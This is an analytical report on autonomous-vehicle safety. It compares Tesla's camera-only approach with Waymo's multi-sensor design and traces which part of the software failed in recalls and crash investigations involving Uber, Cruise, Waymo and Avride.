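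Ice is different again, because a car can detect everything on the road and still be unable to stop. Vassilev and colleagues estimate the braking distance in metres as

s²/(250f)

where s is the speed in km/h and f is the friction between the tyres and the road. At 50 km/h a car needs about 13 metres on dry asphalt, where f is 0.75. It needs 40 metres on a wet road with f at 0.25, and 100 metres on ice with f at 0.1. With a second to react, the total on ice is 114 metres. To stop in the same distance as on the dry road, the car would have to slow to about 23 km/h.

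By the same calculation, a vehicle whose lidar detects a dark car at 48 metres in fog could travel at about 47 km/h on that wet road and still stop in time, if detection at that distance were reliable. Thick fog mainly limits the sensors, so a driverless car has to slow down as the detection distance shrinks. More training data would probably help most with darkness and heavy snow, because networks differed greatly in those conditions or had seen too few examples of them. On ice, a service has to slow down or stop running however good its perception becomes.

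## Whether cameras alone are enough

Tesla's cars rely on cameras, without lidar or radar, while Waymo's use all three. Both companies now run taxis with no one on board responsible for driving, so a camera-only car can evidently drive itself at least some of the time. The dispute is about how safe such a car can become.

### What Tesla and Waymo claim

After Elluswamy (2026), Tesla's head of AI, gave the conference talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* in January 2026, an audience member asked why he was so convinced that cameras were enough. He replied that many people had driven there using their own eyes. He said that cameras "have enough information already" and that the remaining problem is extracting it. In his account, engineers turned to other sensors in the 2000s only because the software of the time could not extract enough information from images.

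The early history partly supports him. Miller describes a Mercedes with only cameras that drove itself for 95% of a 1,600-kilometre journey in 1995. Its computer needed several video frames to work out how far away another vehicle was, so it could not cope when a car suddenly cut in. Slow computing caused much of that problem, and computers are now far faster.

Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov gave the opposing view in mid-2026 at Startup School, run by the investment firm Y Combinator. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* notes that he never mentioned Tesla by name. He accepted that humans prove driving by sight is possible, and he called cameras a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human performance. But he said that for a driverless car that is much safer than people, weak sensing makes safety gains level off "way too early"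 (CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026)).

The two claims can be written as a sum. Let S be the rate of failures that better software could prevent, and L the rate of failures that occur because the sensors did not record enough. The total failure rate is

F = S + L

Suppose S starts at 100 failures per million hours and halves every year, while L stays at 5. The total falls to about 8 after five years and 5.1 after ten. After that, more work on software makes almost no difference. This differs from the "march of nines", in which progress is slow but has no fixed limit. If another sensor supplied the missing information in nine cases out of ten, L would fall to 0.5. In effect, Elluswamy believes that L is already negligible for cameras, and Dolgov believes that it is too high for a driverless car.

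Human drivers show only that L can be as low as the human crash rate. It could be much lower, since many human crashes come from drinking or distraction. But to match Waymo's record on serious injuries, a camera-only car would need an L well under a tenth of the human rate for such crashes.

Whether cameras alone are enough also depends on how the car drives, since a car can slow down when fog or darkness shortens its view. Weak sensing then makes trips slower rather than more dangerous, although a taxi that crawled whenever the light was poor would lose its passengers. Slowing down works only if the car can detect how far its cameras can see.

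### Cost and data

Cost used to be one of the strongest arguments for using only cameras. Miller estimates that in 2019 a Waymo might have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to the price of a car. Dolgov said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in March 2026 that Waymo's sixth-generation hardware costs about as much as an advanced driver-assistance system, and that a decent car radar now costs tens of dollars.

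Electrek has heard that a complete Waymo, including the car, will soon cost around $60,000, and puts Tesla's remaining cost advantage at about $20,000 per vehicle. If a taxi lasts 300,000 miles, the difference is about seven cents a mile. That could still matter to a company competing on fares, but it no longer makes lidar impractical.

Cheaper cars also produce more training data, because a company can put more of them on the road. Elluswamy said that Tesla's fleet could supply 500 years' worth of driving data every day, from which the company selects unusual events such as a passing fire engine. This data is a real help in reducing S but does much less to reduce L, because more recordings of dark streets will not help if the cameras recorded no trace of the pedestrian.

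### When sensors disagree

Another argument for cameras alone is that extra sensors can contradict them, and the software must then choose which reading to use. A radar may detect a stopped vehicle where the camera shows only a bridge. If the car brakes every time this happens, it endangers the traffic behind, but if engineers train it to ignore the radar, the radar adds little. At a Tesla event in 2019, Andrej Karpathy called lidar a "crutch" that gives a false sense of progress.

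In Waymo's software, each kind of sensor has its own encoder, a network that converts raw readings into learned features. Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint that the software combines the features from all the encoders into one view of the scene, rather than making a separate estimate from each sensor and comparing them. At Startup School he said the sensors are "not backups to each other".

A simple calculation shows why combining them can be better than keeping one in reserve. Suppose a person is as likely as not to be in the road, and the car brakes if it is at least 80% sure that someone is there. The camera data alone would make it 60% sure, the lidar data 70% and the radar data 70%. None of these is enough. But if the sensors' errors are independent, the odds multiply:

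(0.6/0.4) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) ≈ 8.2

Odds of 8.2 to 1 correspond to a probability of 89%, so the car brakes. A car that used lidar only after its camera failed would have kept driving.

Dolgov described a Waymo in San Francisco that was edging round a bus when it detected a pedestrian on the far side. It slowed down and moved wider before the person came into view. He first thought this had to be noise or coincidence. In fact, lidar pulses had passed under the bus and reflected faintly off the person's moving feet. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, but a camera could have recorded those feet only if it also had a view under the bus.

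An extra sensor can make perception worse if the car relies on it too heavily when it fails. In the K-Radar tests, a fusion network with its camera covered scored worse than one with no camera, until researchers trained it to discount unreliable pixels. Engineers can therefore reduce the problem of sensor disagreement without removing the sensors.

Extra sensors don't help much without good software. In 2004 a Humvee called Sandstorm, equipped with cameras, lidar and radar, got only 7.4 miles in a desert race for driverless vehicles organised by the Pentagon's research agency. A year later Stanford's car, Stanley, completed a 132-mile course with the same kinds of sensor. Miller attributes Stanley's success to fusing their data into a consistent model. Elluswamy is right that interpretation matters enormously, but Stanley did better than Sandstorm by making better use of several sensors,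 which is Waymo's approach.

### Darkness, dust and a covered lens

Dolgov showed several scenes in which a camera recorded little useful information. In a Phoenix dust storm, the camera image was almost blank, while the lidar clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside. In other scenes, people climbed over a concrete barrier onto a road at night, and children chased dogs across a street with no light on them.

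These examples show that lidar sometimes detects people whom cameras barely record, but Waymo chose the examples, so they do not show how often this matters. An image that looks black to a person may also contain faint detail that a network can use. Tesla makes a similar argument about glare, telling investors in April 2025 that the "direct photon-counting" it had developed eliminates the loss of camera performance. This apparently means giving the network the sensor's raw readings instead of an image processed for human viewing. That would preserve faint detail, but it could not recover light that dust had blocked or detail lost in saturated pixels.

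Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint that lidar can do better or worse than a camera in bad weather, depending on the size of the particles in the air.

A covered lens is a simpler problem. Dolgov said that a single leaf on a sensor can stop a robot. He showed a Waymo that had caught a tree branch its wipers could not remove. The car used its other sensors to return to the depot. Tesla's cars have eight cameras, so a car that loses one can still see with the others. But the remaining seven may not cover the same direction, and they all share the same weaknesses in darkness and glare.

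### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a federal investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system in October 2024 after crashes in poor visibility. The investigation, PE24031, covers about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with Full Self-Driving on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

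In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) expands the case to 3,203,754 vehicles and counts nine crashes, including the fatal one. The analysis focuses on Tesla's degradation detection system, the software that should warn the driver when the cameras can no longer see well enough.

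Tesla introduced that software when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that had impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until just before impact. Tesla's replies to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one the car lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

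Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version and is examining six more recent incidents. It believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine crashes.

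NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, asks about an internal document named "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had supplied earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of what a vision-only system cannot do, and demands the related emails, test records and safety assessments. The document's title suggests that someone at Tesla thought radar had prevented failures. But the letter does not disclose the document's contents, so it is impossible to tell how many cases it covers or how strong its evidence is.

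The agency also wants to know how far the cameras can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and which kinds of poor visibility the system cannot recognise. It asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also lists public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, including a claim that the system can drive "in whiteout conditions", and asks whether they match what the system can do.

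Tesla had until 12 August to reply. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

The case is good evidence that this camera system has failed to detect when visibility was too poor for it, but weaker evidence that cameras alone cannot be enough. We cannot calculate a failure rate from nine crashes without knowing how many miles Teslas drove in glare or fog, and human drivers crash in those conditions too. The alleged defect is also a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, which Tesla might be able to fix without adding a sensor.

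### How a car can tell that it cannot see

If a detector finds nothing ahead, the road may be empty or fog may be hiding a lorry. To tell which, a car needs to estimate how far away it could currently detect a lorry. Camera images offer some clues. For example, lane markings fade at a shorter distance than usual in fog, and glare leaves patches of plain white.

Radar and lidar provide a more independent check. If the radar reports a vehicle 100 metres ahead and the cameras report an empty lane, one of them must be wrong, and the car can slow down before determining which. Critics of sensor fusion worry about this kind of disagreement, but it is also a useful warning. It can fail when several sensors deteriorate together in heavy snow, so a Waymo also has to monitor how well its sensors are working.

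A system that relies on a human to respond must warn them early. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes three seconds to look up, understand the problem and brake will travel 83 metres before the car begins to slow. Braking on dry asphalt takes about another 53 metres, so the driver needs the alert about 136 metres before a stopped vehicle. Fog or dust may still hide the vehicle at that distance. A system that waits until it detects the vehicle will usually warn the driver too late, so it has to warn them about the poor visibility itself.

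Early warnings produce false alarms, however. Suppose a car seriously loses sight of the road in one minute out of 1,000, and its monitor catches 99% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of the clear ones. About ten in eleven alarms will then be false, and drivers may learn to ignore them. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its counts of correct and false alarms, and for how long the system takes to alert the driver after it loses visibility.

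A driverless car has nobody to alert, so it must slow down or stop by itself. The same false alarms would cause needless braking. But a car that starts braking as soon as its monitor detects poor visibility avoids the three seconds a driver might need to react. NHTSA's investigation covers the supervised system in customers' cars, so its findings do not show how well Tesla's robotaxis handle poor visibility.

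### The record of Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's evidence for its cameras comes mostly from supervised driving. Elluswamy showed a chart in which cars using Full Self-Driving went at least twice as far between collisions as manually driven ones, over billions of miles. Since a person was supervising, the result measures the cameras, the software and the human together. Senator Markey's office has also criticised Tesla for publishing comparisons between its newer cars and the whole American fleet, which is much older, and for counting only crashes in which the system was active in the five seconds before impact.

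Tesla's robotaxis should provide a better test, but their early record is hard to interpret. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a human safety monitor. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) takes its count from Tesla's reports to NHTSA. Fortune (2026) estimates that the cars had driven 800,000 miles by mid-January, which works out to one crash every 57,000 miles.

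That estimate extends a figure of roughly 700,000 paid miles through November (DSHR's Blog, 2026). If it leaves out miles the cars drove without a passenger, the true crash rate per mile was lower. But the safety monitors probably prevented some crashes, so the rate would probably have been higher without them.

How Tesla's robotaxis compare with human drivers depends heavily on which human crashes are counted. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) calculates that they crashed almost nine times as often as people do, based on one police-reported human crash every 500,000 miles. If unreported minor collisions are included, the human rate rises to one every 200,000 miles and the ratio falls to about 3.5.

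Waymo also compares badly with human drivers on this measure. TechSpot cites NHTSA records of 1,267 Waymo crashes over about 125 million driverless miles, or one every 99,000 miles. That is twice the human rate, even when the human figure includes minor collisions, although Waymo has far fewer injury crashes. Many of the reported incidents are trivial or involve another driver hitting a stationary car. Tesla's high count is therefore weak evidence that its robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers.

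Tesla's rate was higher than Waymo's, but 14 crashes are too few for a firm comparison. If crashes are independent, chance alone means Tesla's true rate could have been anywhere from one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000, a range that just includes Waymo's. The fleets also drove in different places.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether poor sensing caused any of Tesla's 14 crashes. DSHR's Blog reports that Tesla redacted the descriptions of its crashes as confidential business information, while Waymo and the other operators published theirs. Electrek argues that Tesla's results "line up" with the limit Dolgov described, but cars with perfect perception and poor planning could have had the same number of crashes.

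Tesla started offering rides without safety monitors in January 2026. By the middle of the year, its cars had driven 380,000 miles without monitors, according to Electrek, compared with 220 million for Waymo. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 1.4 injury crashes over Tesla's distance and a 24% chance of having none, so even a record with no injury crashes would have shown little about how safe Tesla's cars are compared with human drivers.

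The service has grown since then. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla began commercial rides on 3 September in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The agency is auditing how Tesla certified that the car meets safety standards. In October it began considering a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed in school zones (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). The petition includes three videos and lists no crashes. Even if the allegation is correct, the robotaxis may be misreading signs, using the wrong school hours or choosing the wrong speed, and lidar would not help much with any of these problems.

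### What would settle the dispute

Tesla could provide much of the missing evidence by publishing its driverless miles separately, with a description of every crash. It has announced more than 10 million robotaxi miles in total. Over 10 million miles, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes at Waymo's benchmark rate, while cars with Waymo's own rate would have about seven. If all of Tesla's miles were driverless, that difference would be large enough to detect. Comparing serious injuries would take much longer, since even human drivers would have only about two over that distance.

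Austin is a good place for the comparison because both companies operate there. The figures would need to cover the same roads and hours, and include how often each fleet slowed down or suspended service in poor visibility. A camera-only service that paused for every dust storm might match Waymo's crash rate even if its perception were worse.

Equal crash rates over a long enough distance would show that cameras can be enough, at least in Austin. A worse record for Tesla would be harder to interpret, because Elluswamy could reply that better software will extract more from the same images. Investigators would have to check whether the cameras in each crash had recorded any usable information about what the car hit.

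Every car that drove Waymo's more than 200 million miles had lidar and radar as well as cameras, so Waymo can't conclude from those miles, as it does, that cameras are insufficient. It could test the claim more directly by removing the lidar and radar data from its recordings, training a camera-only driver on increasing amounts of the remaining data, and testing each version in closed-loop simulation. If the safety curve flattens as Dolgov says, the camera-only driver's failure rate should level off well above the full system's. Tesla would have reason to distrust a test designed by its competitor, so Waymo would need to let outsiders examine the recordings and try to train a better camera-only driver.

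## What recalls and crash investigations show about which part failed

Recall reports and crash investigations can sometimes show which part of a self-driving car failed, which crash totals can't. An American company that finds a safety defect in its cars must report it to NHTSA as a recall, even if a software update has already fixed it. Waymo filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. In at least three, its cars had detected the relevant hazard or signal but still drove wrongly.

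### How to trace a failure

An investigator can follow the person, object or signal that mattered through the car's software and ask five questions:

- Did a sensor record a usable trace of it?
- Did the scene model describe it correctly, including its type, position and speed?
- Did the software work out what it meant for driving?
- Did the software predict correctly what would happen next?
- Did the car take a path and speed that suited the situation?

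Investigators can use raw recordings to check whether the sensors failed, but to check the other parts they need logs of the software's output at the time. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter about school buses, asked Waymo for video of each incident, starting at least 30 seconds before the violation. It also asked for the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, synchronised with the video. If these did not explain the car's behaviour, Waymo had to add views of its perception software's output. The agency also asked when the car had requested remote help and what the remote worker did.

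The earliest error isn't always the cause of a crash. If a car labels a cyclist as a motorcyclist and then hits them, engineers can replay the scene with the right label. If the car still hits the cyclist, something else caused the crash. Sometimes correcting either of two errors would have prevented the crash, so blaming only one is arbitrary. Engineers also expect later parts of the software to allow for the weaknesses of earlier ones. If the software can't determine whether a lane is closed, the car should slow down. If it doesn't, its planning is at fault as well as its understanding.

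### Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

In one of the best-documented cases, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct how the software had interpreted the scene from moment to moment.

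The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was then about 110 metres away, travelling at 44 mph, and a car at that speed can brake to a stop in about 27 metres on dry asphalt. But the software first labelled her a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle and unknown object, and changed to bicycle 2.6 seconds before the impact. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It usually treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would stay in their lanes, so it did not predict that she would walk in front of the car. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

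The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, so that false alarms would not cause hard braking, and the car travelled almost 20 metres in that second. The human operator had been looking at a phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Perception failed in the narrow sense that the software mislabeled the pedestrian. But a tracker that kept her past positions regardless of the label could have shown that she was moving steadily across the road, and the car might then have braked in time without ever identifying her. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor, so an official cause may not identify which part of the software failed.

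In the Cruise case, the software misclassified a collision after it happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Engineers whom Cruise hired to analyse the crash found that a side camera had recorded her legs, but the software had neither classified nor tracked them. The software had registered the crash as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after that type of collision. The planner worked as programmed, but the scene model omitted the person under the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to change how they responded to collisions.

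### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports of a Waymo driving around a stopped bus (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In the original incident, in Georgia, a Waymo came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. It passed in front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and turned left around it. The stop arm was on the far side of the bus, so it may have been out of the car's view until the car was already turning. The public record doesn't show what the software had detected.

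Waymo explained a larger group of incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as being in a bus's way, and the car drove on.

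These cars evidently sensed the bus, since they stopped or slowed for it. Waymo attributes the change to prediction in its report, but understanding was probably also at fault, because an extended stop arm is strong evidence that a bus is not trying to leave. Waymo changed the planning so that staying stopped for a school bus now takes priority over getting out of the way, which should work even if the software still misjudges what the bus is about to do.

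The first known event was on 22 September 2025. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events, and the company updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted more violations. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed Waymo on 24 November about 19 incidents the district had documented. She asked whether Waymo would stop driving when students travel to and from school, as the district had requested (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused to suspend its service and said its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

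The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that five of the violations came after Waymo told the district in a 5 November letter that updates were in place. Waymo didn't finish updating every car until 17 November, so the cars involved may not have had the new software yet. But the district also reported a violation on 1 December, after every car had been updated (CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*).

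The immediate cause of a violation on 12 January 2026 was instead a remote worker's wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students on a clear, dry morning. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

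In this case the car had sensed the bus, but its software was apparently uncertain whether the signals were active. It sent that question to a human worker, who gave the wrong answer. Testing the detector alone would not have revealed this problem. A better detector might have prevented the violation, but only by making the software certain enough to keep the car stopped without human input. The NTSB did not describe what the worker could see on screen, and had not determined the probable cause when it published this account in March. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting.

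On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether Waymo's update had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, reports that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

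The update may have worked even though most of the violations came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and about eight months of school followed before the query began, so most violations would have come after the update even if the monthly rate had fallen to a third of its earlier level. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The January incident shows that a car could pass a bus for a reason the update did not address. In its 2025 letter, NHTSA asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let the agency compare violations per encounter before and after the update.

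In a separate case, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* records that Waymo reported minor injuries. The SUV may have blocked every sensor's view of the child until it was too late to stop. If so, the main issue is whether the car should have been going more slowly, given the school, the crossing guard and the row of double-parked vehicles. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

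### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, during severe weather in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, then continued at reduced speed. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* identifies the city.

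The summary in NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) states that a car may slow and then drive into standing water, but not whether its sensors detected the water. Waymo's fuller account shows that the sensors had recorded the water and that the software had marked it as a possible hazard.

Waymo did not disclose what probability its software assigned to the road being impassable, so we can't tell whether the software misjudged the scene (with an estimate of 5%, say) or the planner wrongly continued despite a high estimate, such as 60%. Waymo also did not explain why the fault was limited to faster roads. The planner may have given more weight there to the danger of stopping in front of other traffic, and slowed down as a compromise. Slowing down would be sensible for a shallow puddle, but a car can lose control in deep water even at low speed.

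As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars off fast roads when and where flooding was likely. These changes did not make the cars better at judging water. The company was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May. Several Waymos got stuck in flooded San Francisco streets that November, but the news coverage doesn't show whether their software had misjudged the depth.

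### Construction zones and closed lanes

It is harder to tell which part failed in Waymo's next recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described 13 occasions when its cars drove into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April did so after passing ramp-closure signs. Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. The cameras may not have recorded the signs clearly, or the software may have failed to read them. The software may also have read them but not connected them to the ramp the car was about to take, which would be a failure of understanding.

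On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that closed off a lane. The company said the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If the software recognised the closure but the car moved into the lane anyway to avoid something else, planning failed; if it did not recognise the closure, perception failed.

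The report mentions no collisions with cones, and a car that drives between cones has probably located them as obstacles. It may still have lacked the information that a row of cones closes a lane.

NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes cars that could enter a closed zone and continue "at speed". Inside the zone there may have been many more clues, such as machinery and workers in the road, so the software had also failed to correct its original mistake.

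Waymo's update covered both of its explanations by improving the recognition of construction zones and raising their priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the affected cars by 29 June.

Eight more similar incidents happened between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson called the company's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones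 where people were working.

The spokesperson cited three cars that had entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and a car that appeared to try to get past a police traffic break. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates these events to 5 and 6 November, but 9 November fits the recall's figures and KQED's account better for the Burlingame entries.

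*Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) explains that in a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder to overtake them before police blocked it. It had presumably located the police cars, since it was steering round them, but the software apparently did not interpret their movements as an order to stay behind. This looks like a failure of situational judgement, but the evidence is a video, and the car's logs could show a different cause.

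Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in the Bay Area and the four other areas where it had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It continued to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. The company called the events "largely isolated incidents" and said the Burlingame entries had caused no injuries or collisions. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it reopens the freeways. The agency has set no timetable.

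On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each of which appears to cover its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Recall 26E086 concerns closed freeway lanes. By the end of November Waymo had no final remedy, so its driverless cars were staying off freeways. Waymo has described what the cars did but hasn't given a cause. Since the June update was meant to improve both recognition and priorities, we can't tell from the new incidents which was still inadequate.

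### An officer hidden from view

The other November recall concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the general fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the car probably started moving when it could no longer detect the officer.

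The car had already sensed the officer, interpreted the gesture and responded correctly, but it then seems to have lost the instruction. A scene model has to retain facts that the sensors can no longer confirm. When a pedestrian passes behind a van, a tracker does this by estimating where the person is now. An instruction to wait has no position to estimate, so the software needs another way to determine when it has expired. It is also possible that the software retained the instruction but the planner gave it too little weight. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

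### Avride's crashes with ordinary vehicles

The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, summarises a federal investigation of Avride, a start-up that works with Uber. The investigation began on 6 May 2026, after NHTSA had identified 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, Texas. Each car had a safety monitor at the wheel. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or into their paths, failed to slow for stopped or slow-moving vehicles, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. One crash caused a minor injury.

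Any of these crashes could have begun with a missed detection or with a bad decision based on an accurate model of the scene. NHTSA said the cars' performance might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Assertiveness could explain a lane change in which the planner expected another driver to give way, but it doesn't explain crashes into stationary objects well. In those crashes, the software may have missed the object or misjudged where its edge was, or the planner may have left too little room.

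In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software might change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. The register's summary of the recall describes the dangerous behaviour but not its cause, and does not mention stationary objects. Avride said that incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage.

Most of Waymo's recalls involve an instruction or an unusual road layout, and few of the events caused a collision. Avride's cars, by contrast, were hitting ordinary vehicles in ordinary traffic. Perception may therefore be much closer to solved at one company than at another, so Waymo's record is not a reliable guide to the whole industry.

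### Counting causes

A few studies have counted causes across many incidents. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), Subho Banerjee and colleagues analysed 5,328 disengagements over about 1.1 million miles of test driving in California. A disengagement occurs when the car's automation gives up control or its human driver takes over. The researchers attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems used for perception and for decisions and control. This is weak evidence about current robotaxis because the software is about a decade old. The companies testing the cars also reported their own disengagements, and a cautious driver may take over before it is clear whether the car would have made a mistake.

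The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, did a similar analysis of more than 5,000 crashes by human drivers in 2020. It attributed 24% to sensing and perception errors alone, and another 10% to incapacitation, such as drunkenness or falling asleep. Self-driving cars that only saw better and stayed alert would therefore prevent about a third of crashes. To prevent the rest, they would also have to avoid errors such as speeding or misjudging what another driver will do. Machines may fail in different proportions from people, but the study shows that many crashes can happen without a perception error.

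Recalls can't reliably show how often each part fails because they are not a random sample of errors. School buses in Austin carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so there is likely to be evidence outside the company when a Waymo passes one, but there is none when a Waymo fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the kerb.

Repeated errors are also more likely to lead to a recall. Suppose a fleet makes 100 different perception errors in a year, each once, and the same planning error 20 times. Engineers can recognise the planning error as a pattern and correct it, while each perception error looks like an isolated event. The company might then recall its cars only for the planning error, even though perception errors were five times as common.

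The company that made the software usually also explains the failure. Waymo left the space for the defect's cause blank on NHTSA's form in its reports on school buses, flooding and construction zones. The causes that can be identified come from Waymo's descriptions of the defects and its chronologies.

The sample also contains few sensing failures. Robotaxi companies often suspend service in bad weather, so they avoid many of the conditions in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, where visibility was too poor for the cameras. The table gives the most likely point of failure in each case.

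| Case | What most likely failed | What the public record leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Description and prediction | Whether a stable label alone would have prevented the death |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Description of the collision and the person under the car | Why the software did not classify the legs that a camera had recorded |
| Waymo, Georgia school bus, 2025 | Unknown | What the software had detected before the car turned |
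| Waymo, school-bus recall, 2025 | Prediction and planning | Whether this fault explains all of the violations in Austin |
| Waymo, Austin school bus, 12 January 2026 | Understanding, after a remote worker's wrong answer | What the worker could see |
| Waymo, child in Santa Monica, January 2026 | Unknown | Whether the car should have slowed before the child appeared |
| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | Understanding or planning | How likely the software considered it that the road was impassable |
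| Waymo, Phoenix construction zones, April 2026 | Sensing, description or understanding | Whether the software had read the signs |
| Waymo, Bay Area construction zones, May 2026 | Understanding or planning | Which of Waymo's two explanations applies |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Unknown | Why the June update did not prevent them |
| Waymo, police traffic break, November 2026 | Understanding | What the car's logs contain |
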